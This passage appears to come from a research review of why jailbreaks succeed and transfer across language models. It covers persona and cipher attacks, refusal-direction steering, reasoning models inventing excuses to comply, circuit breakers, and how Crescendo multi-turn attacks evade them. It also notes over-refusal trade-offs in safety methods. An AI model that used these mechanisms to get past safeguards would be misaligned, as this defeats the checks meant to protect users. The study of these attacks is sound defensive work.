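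A second test gives better evidence of a causal link. The researchers generated new attacks against each student, before and after distillation, by optimizing a string of tokens to add to the request. Attacks made on the distilled students worked better on the teachers than those made on the same students before distillation. Angell described the gain as small for the smallest models and around 50% or more for larger ones. Since these were new attacks, the gain can't come from dropping old prompts that failed on the teacher.

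Angell compared the result to *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In one case, a model trained on another model's number sequences also picked up its preference for owls. But in *Subliminal Learning*, the student and teacher started from the same model, whereas Angell and colleagues paired models from different families. Full answers to everyday instructions also contain far more ordinary information than lists of numbers, so a student could pick up the teacher's way of handling requests from them without any hidden signal.

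### Why role-play spreads further than ciphers

Angell and colleagues also report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. Persona-style attacks use ordinary language to give the model a role, a scenario or a reason to help. In his talk, Angell classed PAIR and PAP's persuasion prompts as persona-style. Many persona-style attacks are strategy-based, as this report uses the term. Ciphers change the text itself, for example by encoding it or removing its vowels.

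Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. This fits a small transfer test by Xu and colleagues, in which PAP's prompts worked far better on new models than CipherChat's did.

Comprehension may partly explain why role-play attacks transfer better than ciphers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, failed to read Base64. In an example from Angell, a model received a request for malicious software with the vowels removed, interpreted it as a request to control another computer, and explained an ordinary remote-access tool. Almost any chat model can follow a role-play prompt, so role-play should transfer to more models even if their representations of it were no more alike than their representations of ciphers.

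A related explanation is that transfer depends on where an attack acts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that acted directly on a language model's internal representations. These jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that attacks on an input all models share, such as text, transfer readily, while attacks on internal representations transfer only if the geometries of those representations correspond across models. If so, some prompts may transfer mainly because every model processes the same language. That could explain the strong transfer between some dissimilar models.

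Even a persona attack can be far from universal. The role-play prompt that Qwen learned to refuse was among the most successful in the benchmark, but it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

### What a model takes the request to be about

Similarity between models doesn't explain how a given prompt gets past a refusal. To explain this, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how models recognize intent in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. They added an unfinished sentence about the request's intent after the request and recorded what the model predicted would come next. Then they removed the request's words one at a time, assigning more importance to a word the more its removal changed the prediction.

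They first tried this on a short request for bomb-making instructions. In Llama-2 7B without safety training, all five words had about the same importance. In the chat version, "bomb" accounted for 37% of the importance and "build" for 21%. When a suffix attack added a string of mostly meaningless tokens, the suffix accounted for 63%, and "bomb" and "build" each fell to 7 or 8%. The text that PAIR wrapped around the request accounted for 67%.

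On Llama-2 13B, which hadn't been used to make the attacks, the added text was less distracting. Its share fell to 35% for the suffix and 43% for PAIR's text, so the harmful words regained some influence. Lin and colleagues conclude that such attacks overfit the source model, meaning that they rely on interactions between tokens that depend on its exact parameters. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share from 63% to 40%, even though the tokens were the same. Across a larger set of requests, word importance changed less between the two models for PAIR's readable prompts than for the suffixes.

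These percentages always add up to 100, so any added text that influences the prediction lowers the original words' share, even if the addition is harmless. The test also uses an unfinished sentence about intent, and what influences how the model completes it may differ from what makes the model refuse.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. It extracted a direction in a model's activations from one class of jailbreaks and used that direction to weaken other, quite different classes. It also found evidence that effective jailbreaks make a model represent a prompt as less harmful. Such a shared mechanism would help explain why very different jailbreaks can exploit the same weakness.

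Lin and colleagues' transfer results also show that success depends heavily on the target model. Suffixes made on Llama-2 7B succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama-2 13B, a larger model from the same family, and 96% of requests to a Mistral model. This suggests that similarity to the source model isn't all that matters. The Mistral model was probably easier to jailbreak with almost any attack. PAIR's prompts were more consistent, with success rates between 56% and 86% on the six targets.

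The rates probably overstate the harm, because any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success. A separate judge gave the answers to PAIR's prompts average harmfulness scores of only 1.5 to 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Shared representations and gaps in safety training

Shared representations and coverage gaps can look like rival explanations. In their 2025 preprint, Angell and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks succeed "not merely due to safety training failing to generalize out-of-distribution" and pointed to a deeper flaw in the representations. In the 2026 version, they claim more narrowly that the *transfer* of jailbreaks is a consequence of similar representations rather than a by-product of safety training. In his talk, Angell said that jailbreaks exploit a lack of generalization and described work on training models to respond to a disguised request as they would to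 the plain one.

The two explanations are compatible if one explains why the weakness exists and the other explains why models share it. A model probably refuses inputs that it represents much like its safety training examples, so a disguised request that it represents very differently from all of them can get through. If a second model has similar representations and similar safety data, it would also represent that request very differently from its examples, so the same prompt would work.

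Other evidence suggests that safety training leaves much of a model's earlier representation intact. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained simple probes to read information from the activations of models that had not yet learned to refuse. Some of the probes still worked on the later, instruction-tuned versions and recovered information those versions would normally withhold. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a parent model's representations could be used to predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned descendant.

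Models that are otherwise alike can still differ greatly because of their safety data, as in the listener's example of a model before and after refusal training. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, fine-tuning also removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness to past-tense requests, probably without much change to how the model represented harmless text.

Models could also share a weakness because their developers left the same kinds of example out of the safety data. If nobody's safety data included long dialogues, every model might be vulnerable to them, even if the models' representations differed. The correlations across the 20 models can't rule this out, because the models' safety data varied in ways the researchers didn't control. The distillation results favour shared representations, since the students weren't trained on the teachers' refusals, but they come from only three pairs.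 A cleaner experiment would train base models from different families on the same refusals, train copies of one base model on different refusals, and then compare how well attacks transfer in the two cases.

The explanations lead to different advice for developers. If the problem is a coverage gap, adding the missing examples should help. Angell and colleagues argue that safeguards trained into a model will remain vulnerable to attacks developed on a distilled imitation, even if developers strengthen them. They recommend separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs. But they didn't give any target model more safety training and measure transfer again, so their experiments don't show that more training would fail.

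Their results also apply more directly to strategy-based attacks than to multi-turn ones, because the researchers tested only single prompts with single replies and measured similarity on short instructions. Two models could represent short instructions similarly and still represent the twentieth message of a conversation differently. An attacker who adapts each message to the target may not need the models to be similar. The models tested were all open-weight and no newer than 2024, so the results may not hold for the larger, closed models in use now.

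## Why do chains of reasoning lead models past a refusal?

Similar representations may explain why a prompt that works on one model also works on another, but not why it works on the first one. Xu and colleagues call many strategy-based attacks "logic-driven", but the rationalization they describe could be any of several processes. It might come from the attacker or from the model, since many current models write their own reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

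### Four mechanisms behind one claim

An attacker can leave the request visible and argue that it is legitimate, for example by claiming a professional role or a research purpose. PAP mainly works this way. If such arguments are what gets past a refusal, the vulnerable models should be those that give weight to a user's stated purpose, as helpful models generally do. The attack should fail where the rule against answering has no exceptions.

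A harmless-looking task can carry harmful content without any argument. With CodeAttacker's programming tasks, the model may never evaluate whether it should answer. The most vulnerable models would be those that can do the task but judge safety by how the request is worded. A model too weak to do the task would be safer. So would a model that checks its own output against a policy, because the output is harmful however the request is worded.

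An attacker can also get a model to accept a series of innocent premises and then ask what follows from them. A refusal at that point would clash with what the model has already written. The attack should therefore work best on models that rarely depart from their earlier text, and better when the model has stated the premises itself than when the user has listed them.

Finally, a model's own reasoning might weaken its refusal just by being long, even if nothing in it justifies complying. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which long, harmless reasoning diluted a model's refusal signal. Only models that reason at length would have this weakness.

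The benchmark by Xu and colleagues allows a rough comparison of argument (PAP) and task diversion (CodeAttacker), because neither attack adapts to the target's replies. PAP succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (62.5% against 49.5%), but CodeAttacker succeeded more often on o1-mini (33% against 10%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (40% against 15%). Newer safety training may help models reject arguments more than it helps them recognize disguised tasks. However, PAP was slightly ahead on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't fit this explanation, and the two attacks differ in many other ways.

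*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which ran 30 attacks on ten models with one judge, also found that success depended heavily on how an attack works. Every attack succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Results on newer and stronger models were extremely uneven, with low average success but a few attacks that worked very well, a pattern that a single weakness to "reasoning" would not produce.

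### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look for these mechanisms inside the model. In chat models that answer immediately, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Yang and colleagues calculate it in the usual way. They record the activation vector at the end of each of 100 harmful instructions that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones. If μ is the average vector for the harmful instructions and ν the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

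r = μ − ν.

Adding a multiple of r to the model's activations while it runs changes its behaviour, which researchers call steering:

x′ = x + αr.

A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α towards complying. A related technique, ablation, removes the part of x that lies along r.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with μ = (3, 1) and ν = (1, 1). Then r = (2, 0), so only the first number relates to refusal. For a harmful request encoded as (3, 2), steering with α = −1 gives (1, 2). The first number now matches that of the average harmless request, and the second, which might encode the topic, is unchanged. Ablation gives (0, 2). Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

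Harmful and harmless instructions differ in more than whether the model refuses them, so r may mix a signal that the request is harmful with a signal to refuse it. Later work found that models encode the two separately. A jailbreak could therefore succeed either because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but complies anyway.

Refusal is harder to isolate in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) calculated refusal directions for four open models that write a chain of thought. Ablating these directions made all four more willing to give harmful answers, but it worked less reliably than on ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

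### Where in the reasoning the refusal forms

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying in the first words of its reply. A reasoning model could make that choice before its chain of thought, during it or at the end. To find out when the choice is made, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave their four models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain. A judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

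For many prompts on every model, the score tended to depend on which chain of thought came before the answer, not just on the prompt. Suppose a prompt has two chains, one that always leads to a score of 0 and one that always leads to 1. The standard deviation of all the scores is 0.5, but within each chain it is zero, so the chain explains all of the variation. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

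The researchers then took 32 prompts per model on which different chains led to opposite outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from each sentence onwards. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's chains of thought, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In one case, the average score was 0.98 after an opening that treated the crime as a puzzle the model was working on, and 0 after an opening that noted someone was asking about the crime. Another opening phrased as a puzzle averaged only 0.18, so this phrasing did not reliably lead to a high score. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on another model trained to imitate the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

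Yang and colleagues tested the chain of thought more directly, using the same DeepSeek model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model towards compliance, then varied how they treated its reasoning.

| Steering towards compliance | Chain of thought | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0 |
| Yes | Original | 39 |
| Yes | Removed | 70 |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94 |
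| No | Rewritten under steering | 48 |

The original reasoning seems to have helped keep the refusal in place, because steering worked much better without it. The last row is the most relevant to jailbreaks. When the researchers gave the model a chain of thought that leaned towards compliance but left its activations alone, it still answered almost half of the requests, so the text itself accounted for part of the effect.

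The experiment covers a single distilled model and has no condition with both steering and the chain of thought removed, so some of the rise from 39% to 70% could come from the missing reasoning alone. The classifier that scored the answers agreed with human labels 86% of the time, which is accurate enough for differences this large but not for small ones. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original chains stressed ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out, but they didn't test whether removing those reasons would have been enough.

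Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give reasons to doubt that the reasoning has much effect on the outcome. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final outcome from a model's activations at the first token of its chain of thought. On four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The first word itself was almost useless as a predictor, so the information was in the activations. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

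They then cut chains of thought short and generated eight final answers from each partial chain. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenter among eight gives 0.44. When the model had written only a fifth of its reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, so most partial chains led to unanimous or nearly unanimous answers.

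The rest of the text often looked like deliberation but did not work that way. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between sentences leaning towards refusal and sentences leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is largely a rationalization after the fact, whereas Xu and colleagues claim that the rationalization comes first and produces the answer.

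These results conflict less than they seem to. A classifier can predict the outcome for most prompts and still fail on borderline ones, and Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts with varying outcomes. Both groups found that what a model writes early on tends to shape what it writes later. An attacker's argument could still matter a great deal, because the model reads it before writing its first token. The argument may work mainly by changing how the reasoning starts, which then influences the rest.

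*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several partly aligned reasoning models, the tendency to refuse was strong early in the reasoning but dropped sharply before the output.

Ri and colleagues found that a chain of thought that starts out helpful tends to end in an answer. This is what we would expect if models stay consistent with premises they have accepted, and it is the closest these experiments come to testing that explanation. But in attacks that rely on such consistency, the model has agreed to the premises with a user, often in earlier replies, and the experiments used only single prompts.

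### Rationalizing without an attacker

The most direct evidence that models rationalize comes from cases with no jailbreak. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models given extra training on mathematics, science or code to improve their reasoning. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the direct requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%. The threshold for a harmful answer was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), but it was the same before and after the training.

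Many of the chains of thought contained excuses that the user had not offered. In response to a question about how to steal customers' card details, one suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Others treated a question as hypothetical or meant for a story. Such excuses appeared in roughly 20–60% of the successful cases, depending on the model. The models still labelled 95–99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them, and most of the chains with excuses had already noted the harm.

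To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach stopped one model's reasoning at each sentence containing an excuse and regenerated that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier text unchanged. They then measured how far each version moved the model's activations along one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. Across 102 hand-checked cases, the excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed these scores by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

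A further test connected these changes in activations to the model's answers. The model originally outlined the harmful plan in about 90% of these cases. When the researchers steered its activations back towards perceiving harm right after the excuse, it refused more often, and even more often with stronger steering.

So a rationalization can help to cause a harmful answer, at least in this model. Persuasion attacks supply similar rationalizations, and Yong and Bach found that the model's own could jailbreak other models. But a rationalization isn't enough by itself. When they retrained the model with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into its data, it refused over 95% of harmful requests, yet about 37% of its safe answers followed a chain of thought that contained a rationalization. The retrained model was less inclined to comply in general, so the same kind of rationalization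 no longer led it to give a harmful answer.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) found a similar loss of safety when comparing reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. For models that had learned to reason by distillation, the attack success rate on harmful prompts was 80%, compared with 20% for the originals. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

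Kini and colleagues describe one way that such a change can happen. If x is the prompt, z the chain of thought and y the answer, then

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

The last factor is the probability of an answer given the reasoning before it. Even if training left this probability unchanged, the model's answers would change if it began to write different reasoning. In other results, models fine-tuned on examples of reasoning refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the original models, so they didn't simply become more obliging.

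This comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training that taught the model to reason. Ri and colleagues came closer by switching the chain of thought on and off in the same model. In each test, 70–97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with and without reasoning. When they reasoned, three of the four models became somewhat more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

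Whether reasoning supports refusal seems to depend on what a model has learned to write before it answers. In the model that Yang and colleagues steered, the original reasoning supported refusal. In models trained only to solve problems, the reasoning often contains excuses for complying, and Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which blocking it made such models substantially safer.

### When reasoning protects a model

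Developers can train that reasoning directly, as OpenAI did with deliberative alignment. This method teaches the model the text of the safety rules, according to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Yamaguchi and colleagues describe two stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model recalls the relevant rules and reasons about them. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model that takes the rules into account.

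GPT-OSS-20B received this training. In tests by Ri and colleagues, it complied with 26.5% of a set of especially difficult harmful prompts, while the other three models complied with between 47% and 87%. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused 45% of the harmless prompts, more than any of the others, so its lower compliance may come partly from a general tendency to refuse.

More time to reason can also help models resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against the attacks. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. As reasoning increased, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. In some settings it rose first, apparently because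 a model needs some reasoning to follow the attack.

Extra reasoning helped much less reliably with harmful requests. Another model rewrote these requests to find a version that would work, and it often found one that the policy didn't clearly forbid answering. Extra reasoning didn't close such loopholes. Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time helps the judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't settle what an unclear one means.

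When a user argues that a request is legitimate, a reasoning model should be able to work out that the user's purpose is irrelevant if the rule is absolute. But if the right answer depends on the purpose, a false claim about that purpose gives the model no error to detect. When the task itself is disguised, a model that checks its output can find the harm there.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, but made them less robust when the intermediate reasoning was accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning best protects models that are already robust. Extra reasoning therefore can't replace safety training, which has to give the model a goal to reason towards.

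Attempts to add safety reasoning afterwards have had mixed results. *RAPO* (2026) argues that a one-sentence judgement in the chain of thought is not enough to resist an attack, and trains models to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. When Ri and colleagues tried this method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 71% to 18%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 21% to 50%. On GPT-OSS-20B, both kinds of error increased. None of the nine methods they tested consistently reduced one error without increasing the other. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports the same trade-off, with over-refusals rising from 1.6% to about 40% under two such methods.

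Persuasion still works on the strongest models, but now much less often. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive message obtained a harmful answer in 3% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1 the rate was 7.63%, within a percentage point of the rate for an attack that searches through many rewordings. Resistance to persuasion can therefore get worse from one version to the next.

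### Is it the logic?

None of these experiments separates the effect of an argument's logic from the effects of the prompt's other features. A typical persuasive prompt also states a purpose, uses fluent and reasonable language, is longer than a plain request, and often sets a task. Any of these might lead the model to comply.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea that sound logic is what leads models past a refusal. Most of the excuses that Yong and Bach found were assumptions with no chain of reasoning to support them, such as a guess that the user was curious. In the sentence-by-sentence experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, openings that meant nearly the same thing led to opposite outcomes, which is hard to explain by the validity of an argument.

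A better test would start with requests that a model reliably refuses, and give it several versions of each:

| Version | What it adds to the request |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Filler | Fluent, unrelated text |
| Purpose | A stated reason, with no argument |
| Broken argument | An argument whose conclusion doesn't follow |
| Intact argument | The same argument with the missing step restored |
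| Task | A harmless-looking task, with no argument |

The request would stay explicit in every version except the last. The filler and the two arguments would have the same length and tone, and each version would get the same number of attempts, with no rewriting after a refusal. The most important comparison is between the broken and intact arguments, which would share almost all their words.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the plain request succeeds 5% of the time, the filler 10%, the purpose 25%, the broken argument 30% and the intact one 32%. The intact argument would beat the plain request by 27 points, but its logic would account for only two of them, while the stated purpose would account for 15.

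The researchers would also have to check that the model can tell the two arguments apart, by asking it in a separate conversation whether each argument's conclusion follows. Otherwise, the arguments might succeed equally often only because the model missed the flaw in one of them. At least some of the requests should be ones that no purpose could justify, so that compliance is clearly a failure of safety training and not a reasonable decision based on false information. The researchers could also test reasoning models with their chain of thought on and off, to see whether reasoning makes the sound argument more effective or helps the model detect the flawed one.

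Researchers could test the effect of consistency by presenting the same premises in two ways. In one version, the user would state the premises, and in the other, the model would agree to them one by one. If the second version got past refusals more often, the model's own agreement would matter as well as the argument.

If jailbreaks with intact arguments clearly work better than those with broken ones, more capable models could be easier to mislead with a valid argument from false premises if they follow arguments better. If both work equally well, the attacks depend on appearing to give a reason. Training a model to find flaws in arguments would then protect it only if it also learned to refuse when it found one.

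## What changes inside a model as the conversation proceeds?

A multi-turn attack can consist entirely of ordinary questions, with no argument, and still lead the model to give an answer it would refuse if asked for it directly. To find out why, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) examined the model's activations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They took harmful answers from the end of such dialogues and measured how the model's representations of those answers depended on the preceding conversation.

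Crescendo is an attack in which the user asks for a little more with each message. One four-turn dialogue went from the history of a war to an improvised weapon that soldiers used in it.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for harmfulness, researchers run harmful and harmless text through the model and save the activation vector of each token at one layer. They train the classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. Unlike steering, probing leaves the model unchanged.

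The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the vector. If x is the vector, w the list of weights and b a constant, the estimated probability that the token comes from harmful text is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w·x + b.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For a token with x = (2, 1), z is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and p is about 0.88, so the probe classifies the token as harmful. For x = (0, 1), z is −2 and p is about 0.12.

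Bullwinkel and colleagues used 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompt-answer pairs, all single-turn. Each token in an answer became one example, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Their probes were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated boundaries than a single list of weights can. They trained one probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and another on a version defended with a method called circuit breakers. On tokens held out of training, the probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate.

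Those figures may slightly overstate how well the probes work. The researchers seem to have split the data by token rather than by answer, so tokens from one answer could appear in both training and test sets. The labels are also crude, since they mark every word of a harmful answer as harmful, even common words like "the".

### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer rather than the request. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models so that generation breaks down once they begin to produce a harmful answer. When Bullwinkel and colleagues directly asked a model protected this way for a text promoting self-harm, it wrote a few disjointed words and then a long run of repeated symbols.

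The method uses a circuit breaker set of harmful answers and a retain set of ordinary conversations and refusals. Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from some of the circuit breaker examples because it could trigger the model's existing refusal before any harmful representation appeared.

During training, they compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. For a piece of harmful text, let h be the vector in the original and h′ the vector in the model being trained. Their cosine similarity is

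cos(h, h′) = (h·h′) / (|h| |h′|),

where |h| is the length of h. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The rerouting loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L₁ = max(0, cos(h, h′)).

At first the two models are identical, so the loss is 1. If h is (3, 4), changing h′ to (4, 3) lowers the loss only to 0.96, while changing it to (4, −3) lowers it to 0. Turning h′ further doesn't help, because the loss can't go below 0.

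A second loss protects the model's other abilities. If g and g′ are the two models' vectors for a text in the retain set, then L₂ = |g − g′|, the distance between them. At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L₁ + α(t/2T) L₂,

where α is a constant. Training therefore starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both losses.

Zou and colleagues argued that the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. If so, the defence should work against unanticipated attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut the average success rate across direct requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%, although its training had not targeted any of those attacks. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached a 100% success rate with a modified version of one attack, but that attack alters the model's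 internal input vectors, which a chat user can't access.

Zou and colleagues limited their claim about circuit breakers to single-turn conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that circuit breakers gave much less protection against automated Crescendo attacks, which they tested with ten harmful requests. The attacks succeeded in 64.2% of runs on the original model and 54.2% of runs on the model with circuit breakers. In each run, another language model wrote the attacker's messages and could use up to ten turns and retract up to ten.

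Comparing 54.2% with 3.8% somewhat overstates the gap, because the two studies used different requests and success criteria. The 3.8% also includes direct requests, which rarely succeeded even before the fine-tuning. PAIR is a fairer comparison for Crescendo, since both use a language model to write and revise messages. Circuit breakers reduced PAIR's success rate by 60%, from 18.7% to 7.5%, but Crescendo's by only 16%.

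The effect on Crescendo also varied by request. Its success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on the request for incendiary weapon instructions, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on the request for firearm conversion instructions. These rates come from few runs. The researchers planned 20 per request, but 7.1% matches one success in 14, so they seem to have left some out.

### The same answer with more of the conversation

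The model that scored the automated runs didn't always apply the criteria as Bullwinkel and colleagues intended, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand against the model with circuit breakers and studied those in depth. The same five attacks also worked on the original model.

For each attack, the experiment kept the final answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model read. At k = 1, the model read only the last user message and the answer. At k = 2, it also read the exchange before that, and so on up to the full conversation. The model didn't write anything new, so the probe classified the same tokens each time, and any change in the results had to come from the history.

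On both models, the share of tokens that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as k rose. It usually dropped sharply from k = 1 to k = 2, but not for the firearm request. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this request may not resemble the harmful examples in the training data. With the full conversation included, the answers were closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones.

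In most of the attacks, a single earlier exchange accounted for much of the change, so the sharp early drop doesn't look like a slow drift over many turns.

The researchers also replaced the whole conversation with a blunt statement of the harmful request and kept the same answer. The share of tokens represented as harmful rose considerably in every case. This contradicts the assumption behind circuit breakers that a harmful answer is represented in much the same way whatever precedes it. The fine-tuning had changed how the model represents harmful answers that follow a plain request or no request. After a Crescendo conversation, the model mostly represented the answer as harmless, and the retain loss had preserved such representations.

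Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may work because no single message is explicitly harmful, so the model's representations stay in a harmless region and it complies. In their account, each reply then becomes part of the context for the next message. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful answer, but the model's representation still resembles that of a harmless conversation.

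### One message instead of several turns

A conversation differs from a single prompt in both content and format. To separate the two, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the entire conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message. This removed the markers that identify which parts the model wrote.

The probe results were nearly identical to those for the original dialogue. When the model with circuit breakers wrote its own answers to these single messages, it produced the harmful material in four of the five cases and refused only the firearm request. The attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation, which makes this impractical as an attack, but other researchers have condensed Crescendo dialogues into shorter single prompts.

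In another condition, they kept the turns but masked the model's earlier replies, so that the final answer could not draw on them. For some attacks, such as one about making an illegal drug, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose, apparently because the model's own replies had helped make the answer look harmless. For others, the share changed much less, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages mattered more.

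These results suggest that a conversation's effect comes from its accumulated content and hardly depends on how that content is divided into turns. They also count against one version of the consistency explanation, that a model is easier to lead to a harmful conclusion if it has stated the premises itself. The content of the model's earlier replies sometimes mattered, but it made almost no difference whether the format attributed those replies to the model or the user.

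It also helps identify the coverage gap that Xu and colleagues blame for multi-turn attacks. If the problem were that multiple turns were unfamiliar, putting everything into one message should have restored most of the refusals. The missing examples may instead be ones in which the last request is harmful only in light of earlier text, which could be very rare even in a dataset with many long dialogues.

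### What the probes can't show

The detailed results come from five attacks of one type on two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. The probes also learned to distinguish two sets of single-turn examples, and a conversation may differ from both in ways unrelated to harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far the probes measure the model's own representation of harmfulness.

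The researchers didn't run a control with an unrelated, harmless conversation before the harmful answer. If that had lowered the share of harmful tokens just as much, the explanation might be that almost any conversation history makes a probe trained without one unreliable, and Crescendo's gradual escalation would have no special role.

The results are also correlational. The team didn't move the answer's representation back towards the harmful region to see whether the model would stop. Yong and Bach did run this kind of test when they steered a reasoning model after its excuses. And because the probes read the answer, they may not capture why the model agreed to write it, which may depend more on the model's state at the end of the user's last message.

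### Newer attacks and models

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined that earlier point. They tested Crescendo, ActorAttack (an earlier name for ActorBreaker) and X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and carry out the attack. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target model, they calculated a harmfulness direction from attacks and harmless conversations, in the same way as a refusal direction.

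As the conversations went on, this direction better separated attacks from harmless dialogues, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. A second direction, calculated from the difference between successful and failed attacks, was only weakly aligned with the first. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harmfulness from the model. The model may answer even when it encodes the conversation as harmful.

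This result seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, possibly because the two studies measured different things. One used probes trained on single-turn examples to classify the final answer, while the other applied directions calculated from multi-turn conversations to the user's last message. Both results could hold if the activations contain evidence of harm in a form that single-turn examples don't reveal. Safety training on single-turn examples could miss that evidence for the same reason, which would fit a coverage gap.

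The separation may have increased partly because the last messages of an attack are often more explicit than the first. The direction may also partly reflect topic, since many of the harmless test conversations started from everyday questions about subjects such as cooking or fictional characters.

Husieva and Alvarez also put whole conversations into a single message, which generally made attacks harder to separate from harmless dialogues. Turn boundaries may therefore matter more than the five Crescendo attacks suggested. But the test didn't measure whether the attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the single-message versions work better or worse.

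*TrajGuard* (2026) found that, on three models, representations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with harmless ones, then moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. In the Crescendo attacks, by contrast, the representations of most of the finished answer still looked harmless. Either gradual escalation has a more lasting effect than other ways of disguising a request, or the two methods place the boundary between harmless and harmful differently.

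### Can a probe learn from conversations?

If the evidence of harm is present in a different form, a probe trained on conversations should find it. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) tested this on attempts to extract private information and on harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts. A general harmfulness probe trained on single prompts never exceeded 65% accuracy on the privacy attacks, and it did little better than guessing at many layers.

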